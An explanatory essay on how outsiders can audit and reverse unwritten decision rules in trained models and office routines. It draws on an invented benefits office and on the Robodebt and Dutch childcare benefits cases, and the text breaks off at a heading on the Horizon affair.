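# Auditing and reversing decisions built into trained models and institutional habits

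## What does it mean for a decision to be built into a model or a habit?

Organisations make some decisions by unwritten rules. Clerks learn these rules from other clerks, and engineers create them, often unintentionally, when they train a computer model on past decisions. Auditing such a rule means finding out what it is and checking what the organisation claims about it. Reversing it means changing it for later cases and correcting the decisions already made under it. Courts, ombudsmen and inspectors have long audited and reversed such rules in offices, but doing so for trained models is recent, and the methods are still unsettled.

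The example here is an invented benefits office that refuses every claim in which the applicant's address history has a gap of more than 30 days. The statute requires only that the applicant live in the district. The 30-day rule entered somewhere between the statute and the refusal letter, and it could be in the office's software, the custom of its staff or a trained model.

### The rule as a line of code

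Suppose a program contains a rule to refuse if the longest gap in the address history exceeds 30 days. Anyone who obtains the code can read the rule, including the 30-day limit. Programmers normally keep a record of who changed each line and when, so there is also someone to ask about the rule, and a single edit would stop the refusals.

Several governments have experimented with publishing law in this form. Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf (2022), in *Explainable AI (XAI) in Rules as Code (RaC)*, describe "rules as code" as putting a legal text into a form that a computer can process. They want the code to follow the structure of the statute as closely as possible, so that experts who did not write it can trace each coded rule back to its legal source. In the benefits office, a reviewer would quickly find that the 30-day line matches no clause of the statute. The Digital Government Hub's *Rules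 as Code* describes a similar arrangement for benefits law, in which anyone could review the legislation, a plain-language version of its logic and the code side by side.

Many coded rules can be read only by their owner's staff. Businesses already employ teams to translate regulations into code, as the OECD (2020), the intergovernmental economic organisation, pointed out in a primer on the subject, and the code often ends up in proprietary software.

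### The rule as staff custom

Clerks could learn to refuse the same claims even if the manual had no line about gaps in address history. New clerks would notice in their first weeks that the supervisor sends back any approval with a gap of more than a month, and they would start refusing those claims themselves. An outsider could read the manual and the refusal letters, but the letters would probably give only a reason such as "residence not proven".

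An auditor would have to ask the clerks about the custom. Some will explain it readily, but others will say, and believe, that they judge each file on its merits. To stop the refusals, the office has to get all the clerks to act differently, and a memo may not be enough if the supervisor keeps sending files back. Researchers who study organisations call a repeated pattern like this a routine. A convention is an unwritten rule that officials treat as binding although no court enforces it.

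### The rule in a trained model

Suppose instead that the office takes a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and trains it further on 50,000 old files, each paired with the decision a clerk made. Engineers call this fine-tuning. The model takes in a file as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces probabilities for the next word of the answer. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and a large model has billions of them. The intermediate numbers it computes for a particular file are called activations.

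Take one old file, with a gap of 45 days, that a clerk refused. At the start of training the model gives the answer "refuse" a probability of 0.40. A standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer, which here comes to about 0.92. The training software works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the penalty and how steeply, and then moves each weight a small step the other way:

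new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the penalty for that weight

After the step, the probability of "refuse" on this file might be 0.41 and the penalty 0.89. The software does this for all the files, usually in batches and often several times. If the clerks refused claims with gaps above 30 days and granted the rest, the weights gradually reach values that reproduce the pattern, even though nobody typed in the number 30.

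Training can also use rewards. The model produces answers, a person or another program scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. In both kinds of training, the weights change only in response to examples or scores.

This matters when somebody tries to put a written rule into a model. Suppose the director writes, "A gap in the address history never counts against the applicant." No procedure copies that sentence into the weights. Staff have to turn it into example decisions, or into instructions for whoever assigns the scores, and what the model learns depends on the cases they cover. The rule applies to a gap of 400 days, but a model trained on examples that stop at 90 days may still count the longer gap against the applicant. The office could also include the sentence in the input with every file. An outsider could then read the rule, but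 the weights would still determine how much it affects the output.

Each example changes many weights slightly, and each weight affects answers about many other kinds of file. The 30-day rule is therefore not stored in any one place, and a stranger who obtains the model can read billions of numbers without finding one that means "30 days". In a tiny model with two or three weights, one of them multiplying the length of the gap, the rule would be nearly as easy to read as code. The engineers can explain which files they used and how they trained the model, but not necessarily what it learned from them. Mowbray and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers of neural networks have little idea what happens in the layers between input and output. The model may not use gaps at all and may instead have learned a shortcut, such as refusing people with many addresses, that gave the same answers on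 the old files. To stop the refusals, the office must retrain the model on different decisions, alter its weights in some other way, add a check outside the model or stop using it.

Customs and trained models both contain embedded rules, which are regularities that govern decisions but are not stated in any text. A model's rules are in its weights, and a custom's are in routine or convention. Code is a useful comparison because it states its rules explicitly.

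### One file, two answers

A line of code that refuses any file with a 45-day gap does so every time. A language model gives each possible answer a probability, and the software normally draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. If the model gives an answer a score s, the probability of drawing it is proportional to e^(s/T), where T is the temperature. If the only possible answers are "refuse", with a score of 2, and "grant", with a score of 1, the software refuses in 73% of draws at a temperature of 1 and in 88% at a temperature of 0.5. At temperature 0 it takes the answer with the highest score, so the same file should get the same answer every time.

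In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which 1,000 identical requests to one open model at that setting produced 80 different texts. They traced the differences to rounding. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1. The order changes with the number of requests a server handles together, which depends on how busy it is. A tiny difference can change a close choice between two words, after which the texts diverge. When He and his colleagues rewrote the arithmetic to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the model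 ran more slowly.

In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) tested whether this affects decisions as well as wording, using work rather like that of the benefits office. The models had to judge whether public documents about blood glucose meters satisfied a given requirement, and to quote their evidence. Suzuki sent 70 requests, five times on each of two days, to 14 commercial deployments, each consisting of one model accessed through one provider's service. In 12 of the 14, the verdict on at least one request changed. In one day's five runs, one file received "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. Most of these services refused or ignored a temperature of 0, so some of the variation comes from ordinary random sampling, but one model that did run at 0 still changed its verdict on 4 of the 70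 requests when accessed through one of its two providers. The quoted evidence changed more than the verdicts did; in one deployment, the verdict changed on 11 requests and the cited passages on 23.

Suzuki also ran an open model on his own machine with the order of arithmetic fixed, and all 700 outputs matched to the last character. So the variation comes from how providers run models, and an office that cares enough can remove much of it. His company built the reproducible system that the paper tests, and nobody outside the company has yet repeated the result. He also did not measure whether the verdicts were right, and a consistent model could still refuse the 45-day gap every time.

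*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three older models, from 2024, on 500 appeals that had split American judges two to one. Each model decided each appeal 20 times at temperature 0. Depending on the model, both sides won at least once on between 10.6% and 50.4% of the questions. A legal expert who read pairs of opposed answers found no unsound analysis in them, only differences in the weight given to each argument. An applicant who received one of these answers would have seen a reasonable explanation and no sign that the same model could also give the opposite answer.

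Human deciders vary too, though the comparison is loose. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined judges who decide whether to release a defendant on a personal bond, and found that most of them treated a pair of similar cases alike between 60% and 80% of the time. Some of the remainder may reflect real differences between defendants, since the cases were similar but not identical. A reviewer can easily give a model the same file 20 times, which wouldn't work with a judge, who would remember it. Repeating the test is useful because the rule in a model is strictly a tendency, the probability of refusal at each length of gap, and one refusal letter is weak evidence of that probability.

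### Four questions, and two kinds of undoing

Someone who wants to do something about the 30-day rule faces four questions, and a yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the others. Can anyone find the rule? Can anyone trace a particular refusal to it? Can the office change it? Can an outsider confirm that the change took place?

A journalist with a thousand outcomes might find the 30-day rule because refusals jump at 30 days. The journalist might still be unable to show that the rule caused the refusal of one particular claim, since its form also lacked a signature. Tracing a single decision requires records of that case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability for autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out long chains of actions, as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify what the agent decided and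 did, during the run and afterwards. Meeting that definition requires logs, but a complete log of the refused claim, with the file, the answer and perhaps some reasoning text, might still not reveal the 30-day rule.

The office could also change the rule without learning what it was, by scrapping the model or replacing the whole staff. Confirming the change is hard. Refusals may fall after the office announces a reform because fewer people with gaps applied. If the clerks now refuse the same people for "incomplete documents", the rule has survived under another name. Even when the rule is written in code, a reviewer who reads the corrected line needs some assurance that this version is the one running.

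Reversing a decision also involves two separate jobs, changing the rule for future cases and putting past cases right. Deleting the 30-day line helps next month's applicants, but the office still needs to identify the people refused last year, decide their claims afresh and pay what it owes them. The OECD's principles for coded rules, which Mowbray and colleagues discuss, provide for both jobs through ways to correct the code and a way for the person concerned to have a human review the decision.

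How hard it is to find the people owed compensation depends on where the rule sat. If it was in code, the office can run its stored files through the old and corrected programs and look for outcomes that differ. If it was a custom, the letters read "residence not proven", and somebody has to go through the files by hand. If it was in a model, the office can try the same rerun as with code, provided it still has the model. Suzuki notes that technical documentation for medical devices must be kept for at least ten years, while providers retire hosted models on a few months' notice. Even keeping the model may not be enough. When Suzuki moved his otherwise reproducible system to a different type of processor, 34 of 776 verdicts changed. An office comparing old and new decisions across such a move could mistake some of the changes caused by the processor for the effect of its reform.

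### Outside reviewers and what they can see

An outside reviewer is a person or body that examines a system without belonging to the organisation that built or runs it. For the benefits office, that might be a court, an ombudsman, a university researcher or an applicant's lawyer. A reviewer who checks only the office's own statements will miss the 30-day rule, because the office never stated it.

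What a reviewer can do with a model depends on her access to it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe the types of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, using terms that come from software testing. With black-box access, the reviewer can only send inputs and see outputs. She could submit invented claims with gaps of 29 and 31 days and compare the answers. With white-box access, she can also see the weights and activations and fine-tune the model. Grey-box access gives her a partial view of the inside, for instance the probabilities behind each answer. The paper adds outside-the-box access, which covers training data, documentation, source code and the developer's own test results. For the benefits office, this would include the 50,000 old files, where the clerks' habit is probably easier to see than in the weights.

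*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model and the minimum an informative audit requires. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) likewise contrasts external researchers, who commonly have black-box access, with a company's internal teams, who may see everything.

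The labels "white-box" and "grey-box" are not quite standard. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sets out a scheme for investigating AI systems after an incident. In this scheme, white-box access also includes the training data, and grey-box access means having the logs, standing instructions and other records of a model in use, but not its weights. The typical holder of grey-box access is an organisation that runs a model it got from someone else, such as a benefits office that bought its model from a supplier. The office's director could read every refusal the model had produced and every instruction her staff had given it, but she would have to ask the supplier for the weights.

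## How can outsiders find the unwritten rules of an institution?

Asking the clerks in a benefits office what rule they follow can fail even when they answer honestly, because people often follow rules that they could not put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. One of his examples, from an earlier book, was cycling. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into the fall, along a curve that depends on the angle of the lean and the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this, and learning the formula would not help anyone to ride.

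People also confidently give wrong explanations of their decisions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer asked.

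Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked for their reasons work out a plausible one rather than remember how they decided. In one test, women read a job application in which the experimenters had varied five details, such as the applicant's academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other women, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect their own ratings. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and the other women's guesses reached 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked the applicant, the readers' correlation was −0.31. The readers' reports were no more accurate than the other women's guesses on either rating.

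Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. They also thought people describe their reasons fairly well when their profession has taught them explicit rules, as with car mechanics. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, took their dispute with the psychologists Ericsson and Simon as typical of how polarised opinion on introspection had become. Ericsson and Simon held that people can accurately report what they are thinking as they work, but are less reliable when asked later for causes. An auditor would therefore probably learn more from a clerk who thinks aloud while working on a file than from interviewing the clerk a month later.

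### Rules that no single clerk knows

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that a firm stores most of its practical knowledge in its routines. Each employee knows their own job and the signals that call for it, such as a certain form arriving on their desk, and nobody has to know the whole. The firm keeps this knowledge by using it, much as people keep up a language by speaking it. They also described a routine as a truce between managers and staff over who does what, so changing the routine may reopen the dispute.

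The 30-day rule could be spread across several people in the benefits office. One clerk might put files with long gaps in a separate tray because they take longer. A colleague might refuse whatever is in that tray because the supervisor otherwise sends those files back. Each could truthfully describe his own part without mentioning a 30-day rule.

In 2003, the organisation researchers Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland distinguished between a routine as people describe it (the ostensive aspect) and as particular people perform it on a particular day (the performative aspect). They treated the written manual as separate from both. Staff use the description to guide and justify what they do, and what they do gradually changes the description. For example, a benefits manual might require proof of residence, while the clerks say that they "look carefully at the address history" and in practice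 refuse any application with a gap of more than a month. Because interviews mostly yield the description, an auditor has to study decisions to learn how staff perform the routine.

### Applications that differ in one detail

An outsider can look for unwritten rules without relying on self-reports by sending an organisation applications that differ in one detail and comparing the responses. In the best-known study of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent each employer four invented résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington. They then counted the calls and emails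 offering an interview.

Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 résumés with white names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black names. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Employers who advertised themselves as "Equal Opportunity Employers" treated Black applicants no better than other employers did, so the written policy was a poor guide to the practice.

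The study measured callbacks, not job offers or wages, and it covered only jobs advertised in newspapers. Some employers may not have noticed the names. A more serious limit for an auditor is that the results describe employers in general, not any particular one. About 83% of the advertisements produced no callbacks. An employer who called Emily and not Lakisha may have been following a rule, or may have picked one of two similar résumés at random.

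Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, designed an experiment to measure discrimination at individual companies. They chose 108 of the largest American firms and applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each, every one in a different county, so that no single manager's habits would dominate the result. They planned to send eight applications for each job, four with white names and four with Black names, and sent more than 83,000 in all. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average.

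Even 1,000 applications to one firm give an imprecise estimate of the gap in how often it contacts each group. If the firm contacts 24% of 500 applicants in each group, and replies independently to each, chance alone will typically shift the gap by about 2.7 percentage points, which is more than the average gap in the experiment. Sending applications with both kinds of name to the same job reduces this error. Kline and colleagues also used the spread of results across all the firms to judge how reliable each firm's result was. They concluded that 23 firms discriminated against Black applicants, using a standard under which at least 22 of the 23 should be correct. The 20% of firms with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

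In the experiment, racial gaps in callbacks were much smaller at firms that called from a few central telephone numbers, which suggests that how a firm organises recruitment matters. The gaps varied little with the outside company that supplied the hiring website, so screening software probably does not explain the differences between firms. But the experiment recorded only applications and callbacks, so it cannot show whether the recruiters at a given firm dislike Black applicants, follow a local custom or have copied one another.

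Kline, Rose and Walters later named the firms and graded 97 of them in *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024). The average racial gap was 24% among firms with the worst of three grades and 3% among those with the best. The grades put an estimated 3.9% of pairs of firms in the wrong order, a rate kept low partly by giving many firms the same grade when the evidence could not separate them. BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, wrote in a summary with the same title (2024) that the grades account for much of the difference between firms. The paper puts the share at roughly 25%, rising to 70% when the grading also takes account of each firm's industry.

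The paper cautions that none of this is a legal finding. In the United States, the legal standing of an organisation that gathers evidence through invented applicants is unsettled, as is whether such statistics could win a case on their own. The method also works only with an institution that accepts applications from strangers. An outsider who sent the benefits office a thousand invented claims would have to forge documents and might be committing an offence. A reviewer with black-box access to a trained model avoids both problems.

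### Working backwards from past judgments

If an auditor cannot send in new cases, she may still be able to get the old ones. Regression is a statistical method that takes a set of past cases, each described by several numbers, and finds the formula that best reproduces the decisions. For the benefits office the formula might be:

score for refusal = constant + a × longest gap + b × number of addresses + c × missing documents

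The computer picks the constant and the weights a, b and c that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the formula's scores and the clerk's decisions. A large value of a would suggest that gaps count against the applicant, whatever the clerk says. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) traces this idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, who wanted to know what a corn-show judge had in mind.

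Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, applied the method to 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used the patients' scores on a personality questionnaire to rate 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a separate formula to each psychologist's ratings, with one weight for each of the questionnaire's 11 scales. The formulas' scores had an average correlation of 0.77 with the ratings, so the weights captured a large part of each psychologist's practice but by no means all of it.

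The patients already had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could also check who was right. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnosis. The formula fitted to that psychologist reached 0.31, although it had learned only from the psychologist's ratings and had never seen a diagnosis. He explained the result with an equation:

psychologist's accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

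Re (0.46) is how well the best possible formula predicts the diagnosis, and G (0.68) is how closely the psychologist's own formula agrees with that one. The accuracy of the psychologist's formula is G × Re, or 0.31. Rs (0.77) is how closely the psychologist keeps to her own formula, and because it is below 1, it lowers the first term to 0.24. C (0.08) stands for any insight that the two formulas miss. It makes the second term about 0.05, too little to make up for the drop from 0.31 to 0.24. Most of the psychologists' departures from their own rules were error.

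The formula an auditor recovers from a person's decisions is more consistent than the person. It describes a tendency and will be wrong about many individual decisions. Dawes also stressed that such a formula simulates a judge without describing how the judge thinks, so a psychologist may not actually multiply 11 scores by 11 weights even if the formula does.

A simple formula can also misrepresent a simple rule. Suppose a clerk refuses every claim with a gap above 30 days and grants the rest, and that gaps are spread evenly from 0 to 60 days. The best straight line through these decisions gives a 47.5% chance of refusal at 29 days and 52.5% at 31, while the true figures are 0% and 100%. The auditor would learn that the gap matters but miss the cut-off. She could find it by adding a variable for "more than 30 days" or by plotting refusals against the gap, but she would first have to suspect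 that a cut-off exists.

When two details often occur together, such as long gaps and many addresses, the regression may give the weight to either. Formulas with different weights can also predict about equally well. In one of Dawes's examples, a formula that weighted three facts about graduate students equally predicted their later ratings better than weights fitted to the data did. So a formula can predict a clerk's decisions well without reflecting the clerk's reasons. Dawes advised having at least 15 or 20 cases for each variable before trusting fitted weights over equal ones, which for Goldberg's 11 scales would be about 165 to 220 patients.

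Researchers have compared the weights that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists say they give to different factors with the weights that regression estimates from their actual judgments. Nisbett and Wilson discussed a review of these studies that found serious discrepancies. They noticed that nearly all the studies also found some agreement, and suspected that the experts were repeating what they had learned in training. The comparison is a useful audit because it shows which factors staff count more heavily than they admit.

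### Giving several people the same case

An office that claims to apply one standard should reach much the same decision whichever clerk handles the case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the lawyer Cass Sunstein describe a direct test of this, called a noise audit, in *Noise* (2021). At an insurance company, executives wrote realistic cases, and underwriters each set a premium without consulting one another. The researchers then compared every pair of premiums set for the same case, dividing the difference between the two by their average. For example, premiums of $9,500 and $16,700 differ by $7,200 and average $13,100, which gives 55%.

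That was the figure for the median pair, though the executives had expected about 10%. Among the claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost the company, the median was 43%. Before the audit, nobody at the company seems to have known that the price of a policy depended so heavily on who happened to quote it.

A noise audit can also separate two sources of disagreement. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein reanalysed a study from around 1980 in which 208 American federal judges sentenced the same 16 invented offenders. Some judges were harsher than others across the board, which the book calls level noise. Judges also differed in which offenders they treated harshly, which it calls pattern noise. The two combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

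total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Differences in judges' overall severity (level noise) and in how they respond to particular kinds of cases (pattern noise) each came to 2.4 years. Because the two combine as squares, the total was about 3.4 years, against an average sentence of 7 years. Pattern noise is more interesting to someone looking for unwritten rules. If a judge is generally lenient but severe with people who have broken a promise to the court, she has a rule of her own, which would appear as pattern noise. Some pattern noise is only mood or fatigue, however, and an auditor could measure that part only by giving the same judge the same case twice without her noticing.

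A noise audit detects disagreement among staff, so it misses rules that they all follow. If every clerk in the benefits office refuses a file because of its 45-day gap, the audit finds no disagreement on that file. The auditor could still find the rule by giving some clerks a file with a 29-day gap and others the same file with a 31-day gap. Noise audits also need the institution's cooperation, and staff who know they are taking part in an exercise may judge more carefully than usual.

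### Comparing the log with the manual

Most offices now handle files in software that records each step with a case number and a time. Process mining analyzes these event logs, and can diagram the procedure staff actually follow or measure how far they depart from the official one. In 2008, Anne Rozinat and Wil van der Aalst published a widely used measure of this departure, called token-replay fitness.

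Suppose the benefits manual prescribes six steps: register the claim, check the applicant's identity, write to the applicant about any doubts over residence, assess residence, decide, and send the decision. In a diagram of this procedure, a step can happen only when a token is waiting for it. Each step consumes its token and produces one for the next step. A computer then replays the log of a real claim on the diagram. If the log shows a step with no token waiting, the computer supplies one and counts it as missing. It counts any token left at the end as remaining.

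In this claim, the clerk never wrote to the applicant:

| Event | Tokens consumed so far | Tokens produced so far | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim arrives | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clerk registers it | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Clerk checks identity | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Clerk assesses residence | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Clerk decides | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Clerk sends the decision | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Case closes | 6 | 6 | 1 |

The token that was waiting for the letter to the applicant is still there at the end, so one token remains. The formula is:

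fitness = ½ × (1 − missing/consumed) + ½ × (1 − remaining/produced)

Here it gives ½ × (1 − 1/6) + ½ × (1 − 1/6), or 0.83. A claim that follows the manual exactly scores 1.

Skipping any one of the six steps gives 0.83, so the auditor can't tell from the number which step the clerk left out. It matters a great deal to the applicant whether that was a duplicate identity check or the only chance to explain a gap. Combining many claims into one score hides more. If clerks skip the letter in 100 claims out of 1,000 and follow the manual in the rest, the fitness of the whole log is 0.99, which looks like excellent compliance, even though those 100 may be exactly the claims with gaps above 30 days. To find out, the auditor has to check what else the claims that departed from the manual have in common.

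A clerk can also perform all six steps in order and apply the 30-day rule inside the fifth. The log then records a decision at 14:05 and has a fitness of 1. Logs contain only what the software records, and staff sometimes tick several boxes at the end of the day. An outsider usually has to get the log from the organisation under examination, which may be unwilling to share it.

### Conventions

Some of the most important unwritten rules govern too few decisions for statistics to be useful. A head of state who by custom appoints the leader of the largest party as prime minister may do so only a dozen times in a generation. Constitutional lawyers look for such conventions with a test from Ivor Jennings's *The Law and the Constitution* (1933). He asked what the precedents are, whether the people who acted in them believed that a rule bound them, and whether there is a reason for the rule. He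 thought a single precedent could be enough to establish a rule if there was a good reason for it, but that many precedents without a good reason would not be, unless the people involved clearly felt bound.

The Supreme Court of Canada applied the test in the Patriation Reference of 1981. Canada's constitution was still a British statute, and Pierre Trudeau's government wanted to ask the British Parliament to amend it one last time, adding a charter of rights and a procedure for Canadians to amend it themselves from then on. Eight of the ten provinces objected. The governments asked the court whether the provinces had to agree.

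The judges held by seven votes to two that the law did not require the provinces' consent, but by six to three that a convention did. The majority on the second question found five earlier amendments, from 1930 to 1964, that had changed the provinces' legislative powers, and the affected provinces had agreed to every one. As evidence that people believed the rule existed, the majority cited statements by politicians, including a 1965 federal government paper that listed the provinces' agreement among the accepted principles of amendment. The reason for the rule was federalism, since one level of government could otherwise take powers from the other on its own. The majority said the rule required a "substantial" degree of provincial consent but did not say how many provinces that meant, only that two were not enough.

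The court would not enforce the convention. The majority explained that judges enforce law and that the penalty for breaking a convention is political. Trudeau could lawfully have gone ahead, but he went back to negotiate and in November 1981 reached an agreement with every province except Quebec. Quebec then claimed that convention gave it a veto. The court rejected that claim in 1982, mainly because Quebec could not show that the other governments had ever accepted such a rule.

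Jennings's second question seems to depend on the kind of self-report that Nisbett and Wilson distrusted. Self-report is probably safer here, because the question is whether ministers felt bound by a rule, not what caused their choices, and because the judges could use statements that politicians had made years before the dispute. Ministers can still have reasons to claim or deny a rule in public. A reviewer might want both an authoritative finding that an unwritten rule exists and an order to obey it, but in this case the provinces got only the finding.

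### Knowing what to look for

All these methods need comparable cases. Economists can create them by changing the name on a résumé, and an insurance company can give its underwriters identical files. A court deciding on a convention has only a few precedents and must argue about which of them are alike. The methods also need records, such as callbacks, old ratings, event logs or ministers' papers. If an office destroys refused claims after a year, its earlier customs become very hard to find, even if nobody intended that.

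The auditor also needs some idea of what the rule might be. Bertrand and Mullainathan varied names because they suspected that race mattered, and their experiment would have missed a custom of rejecting résumés in an unusual typeface. Goldberg could recover weights only for the 11 scales he put in the formula. Dawes thought that when experts make a judgment, they are best at choosing what to look at, which is a reason to involve former clerks or applicants' advisers before designing a test. Even so, guesses are often wrong. Nisbett and Wilson reported that most of the influences they expected to find in their studies had no effect. They discovered the effect of the stockings' position by accident, while studying whether the stockings' smell could sway people.

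## How have rules embedded in administrative routine been exposed and undone?

People harmed by an unwritten rule often notice it before any auditor does, because they know the facts of their own case. This happened with Robodebt in Australia, the childcare benefits affair in the Netherlands and the Horizon affair in the United Kingdom. In each affair, a public body demanded money from people who did not owe it, and kept doing so for years after they complained. Repairing the damage has taken more than five years in all three countries.

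### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. In 2015, the Department of Human Services started looking for old overpayments by comparing the earnings people had reported with their tax records, which usually give a single figure for the year. If the two did not match and the person did not explain why, the system divided the tax figure equally among the fortnights and calculated a debt. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that this method, called income averaging, was inaccurate and did not follow the law on calculating income.

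Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Her tax record shows $13,000 for the year, which averages $500 a fortnight.

| While she was on the benefit | Real figures | Figures after averaging |
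|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $500 − 0.5 × ($500 − $100) = $300 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $3,900 |

The system would calculate an overpayment of $2,600, although she had reported everything correctly. A 10% penalty would bring the demand to $2,860.

Averaging is accurate for people with steady wages, which many people on benefits do not have. An expert witness to the commission explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. The woman in the example could disprove the debt with payslips. But the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so a letter sent in 2016 could concern a job that had ended five years earlier.

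In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers doubted that averaging was legal. By the end of 2016 public criticism was heavy, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the inquiry's report from Australia's financial regulator. People also appealed to a tribunal, and numerous decisions at its first level rejected averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal against them, although an appeal could have led to a public ruling. The department could therefore lose a case, correct that person's debt and keep using averaging for everyone else.

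Deanna Amato's Federal Court case finally stopped the government's practice of raising debts on averaging alone. InnovationAus reported that she learned of her $2,754 debt only when the government took her whole tax refund of $1,709, because the letters had gone to an old address. Two months before the hearing, the government cut the debt to $1.48, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Her lawyers continued with the case, and the government conceded the week before the hearing. In November 2019 it also announced that it would end the practice.

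The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* quotes the court's orders, which state that officials had no evidence that Amato had earned the same amount in all 26 fortnights. The penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful too. Both sides had agreed to the orders, so there was no full hearing, as Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, pointed out. Nobody had to explain in court how the scheme had begun or who had known that it was unlawful. The Royal Commission could demand that explanation, and the government gave it more than 958,000 documents, according to the commission's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

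### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive an allowance in advance for part of the cost of childcare and pay the rest themselves. Suppose care costs €10,000 a year, the allowance covers €8,000, and a mother has proof of paying only €1,700 of her €2,000 share. Under a proportionate calculation, €9,700 of the costs would count, her allowance would fall to €7,760, and she would repay €240. The tax authority's benefits office would demand back the whole €8,000.

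The office believed the law required this all-or-nothing practice, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, agreed for years. In October 2019 the court changed its mind and held that the same law allowed a proportionate calculation. Until then, parents could lose in court even though no sentence in the statute clearly demanded full repayment, because the rule rested on the office's practice and the court's habit of approving it.

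The office used a trained model to help decide which parents to check. The model had learned from earlier applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, and from 2013 it gave applications a risk score. Staff then examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that staff received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using it in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. The office stopped using the model that year.

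A fairer model would have changed which parents the office checked, but the recovery practice would still have ruined those who could not account for a few hundred euros. The office also picked some families without the model, by treating every customer of a suspect childminding agency as a suspect.

The first official criticism came in August 2017, when the National Ombudsman reported on one such group, 232 families whose allowances the office had stopped, and recommended compensation. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the tax authority, had already concluded in a March 2017 memo that the office had acted wrongly in the same case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and it became public only in 2020. Parents who asked for their own files in 2019 received pages of blacked-out text. Much of what outsiders learned came from two journalists and two members of parliament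 who kept pressing for documents.

A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public and published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020. The report blamed the tax authority, the ministers, parliament for passing such a strict law, and the administrative courts for upholding the practice. The government resigned a month later. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of repairing the damage.

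### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

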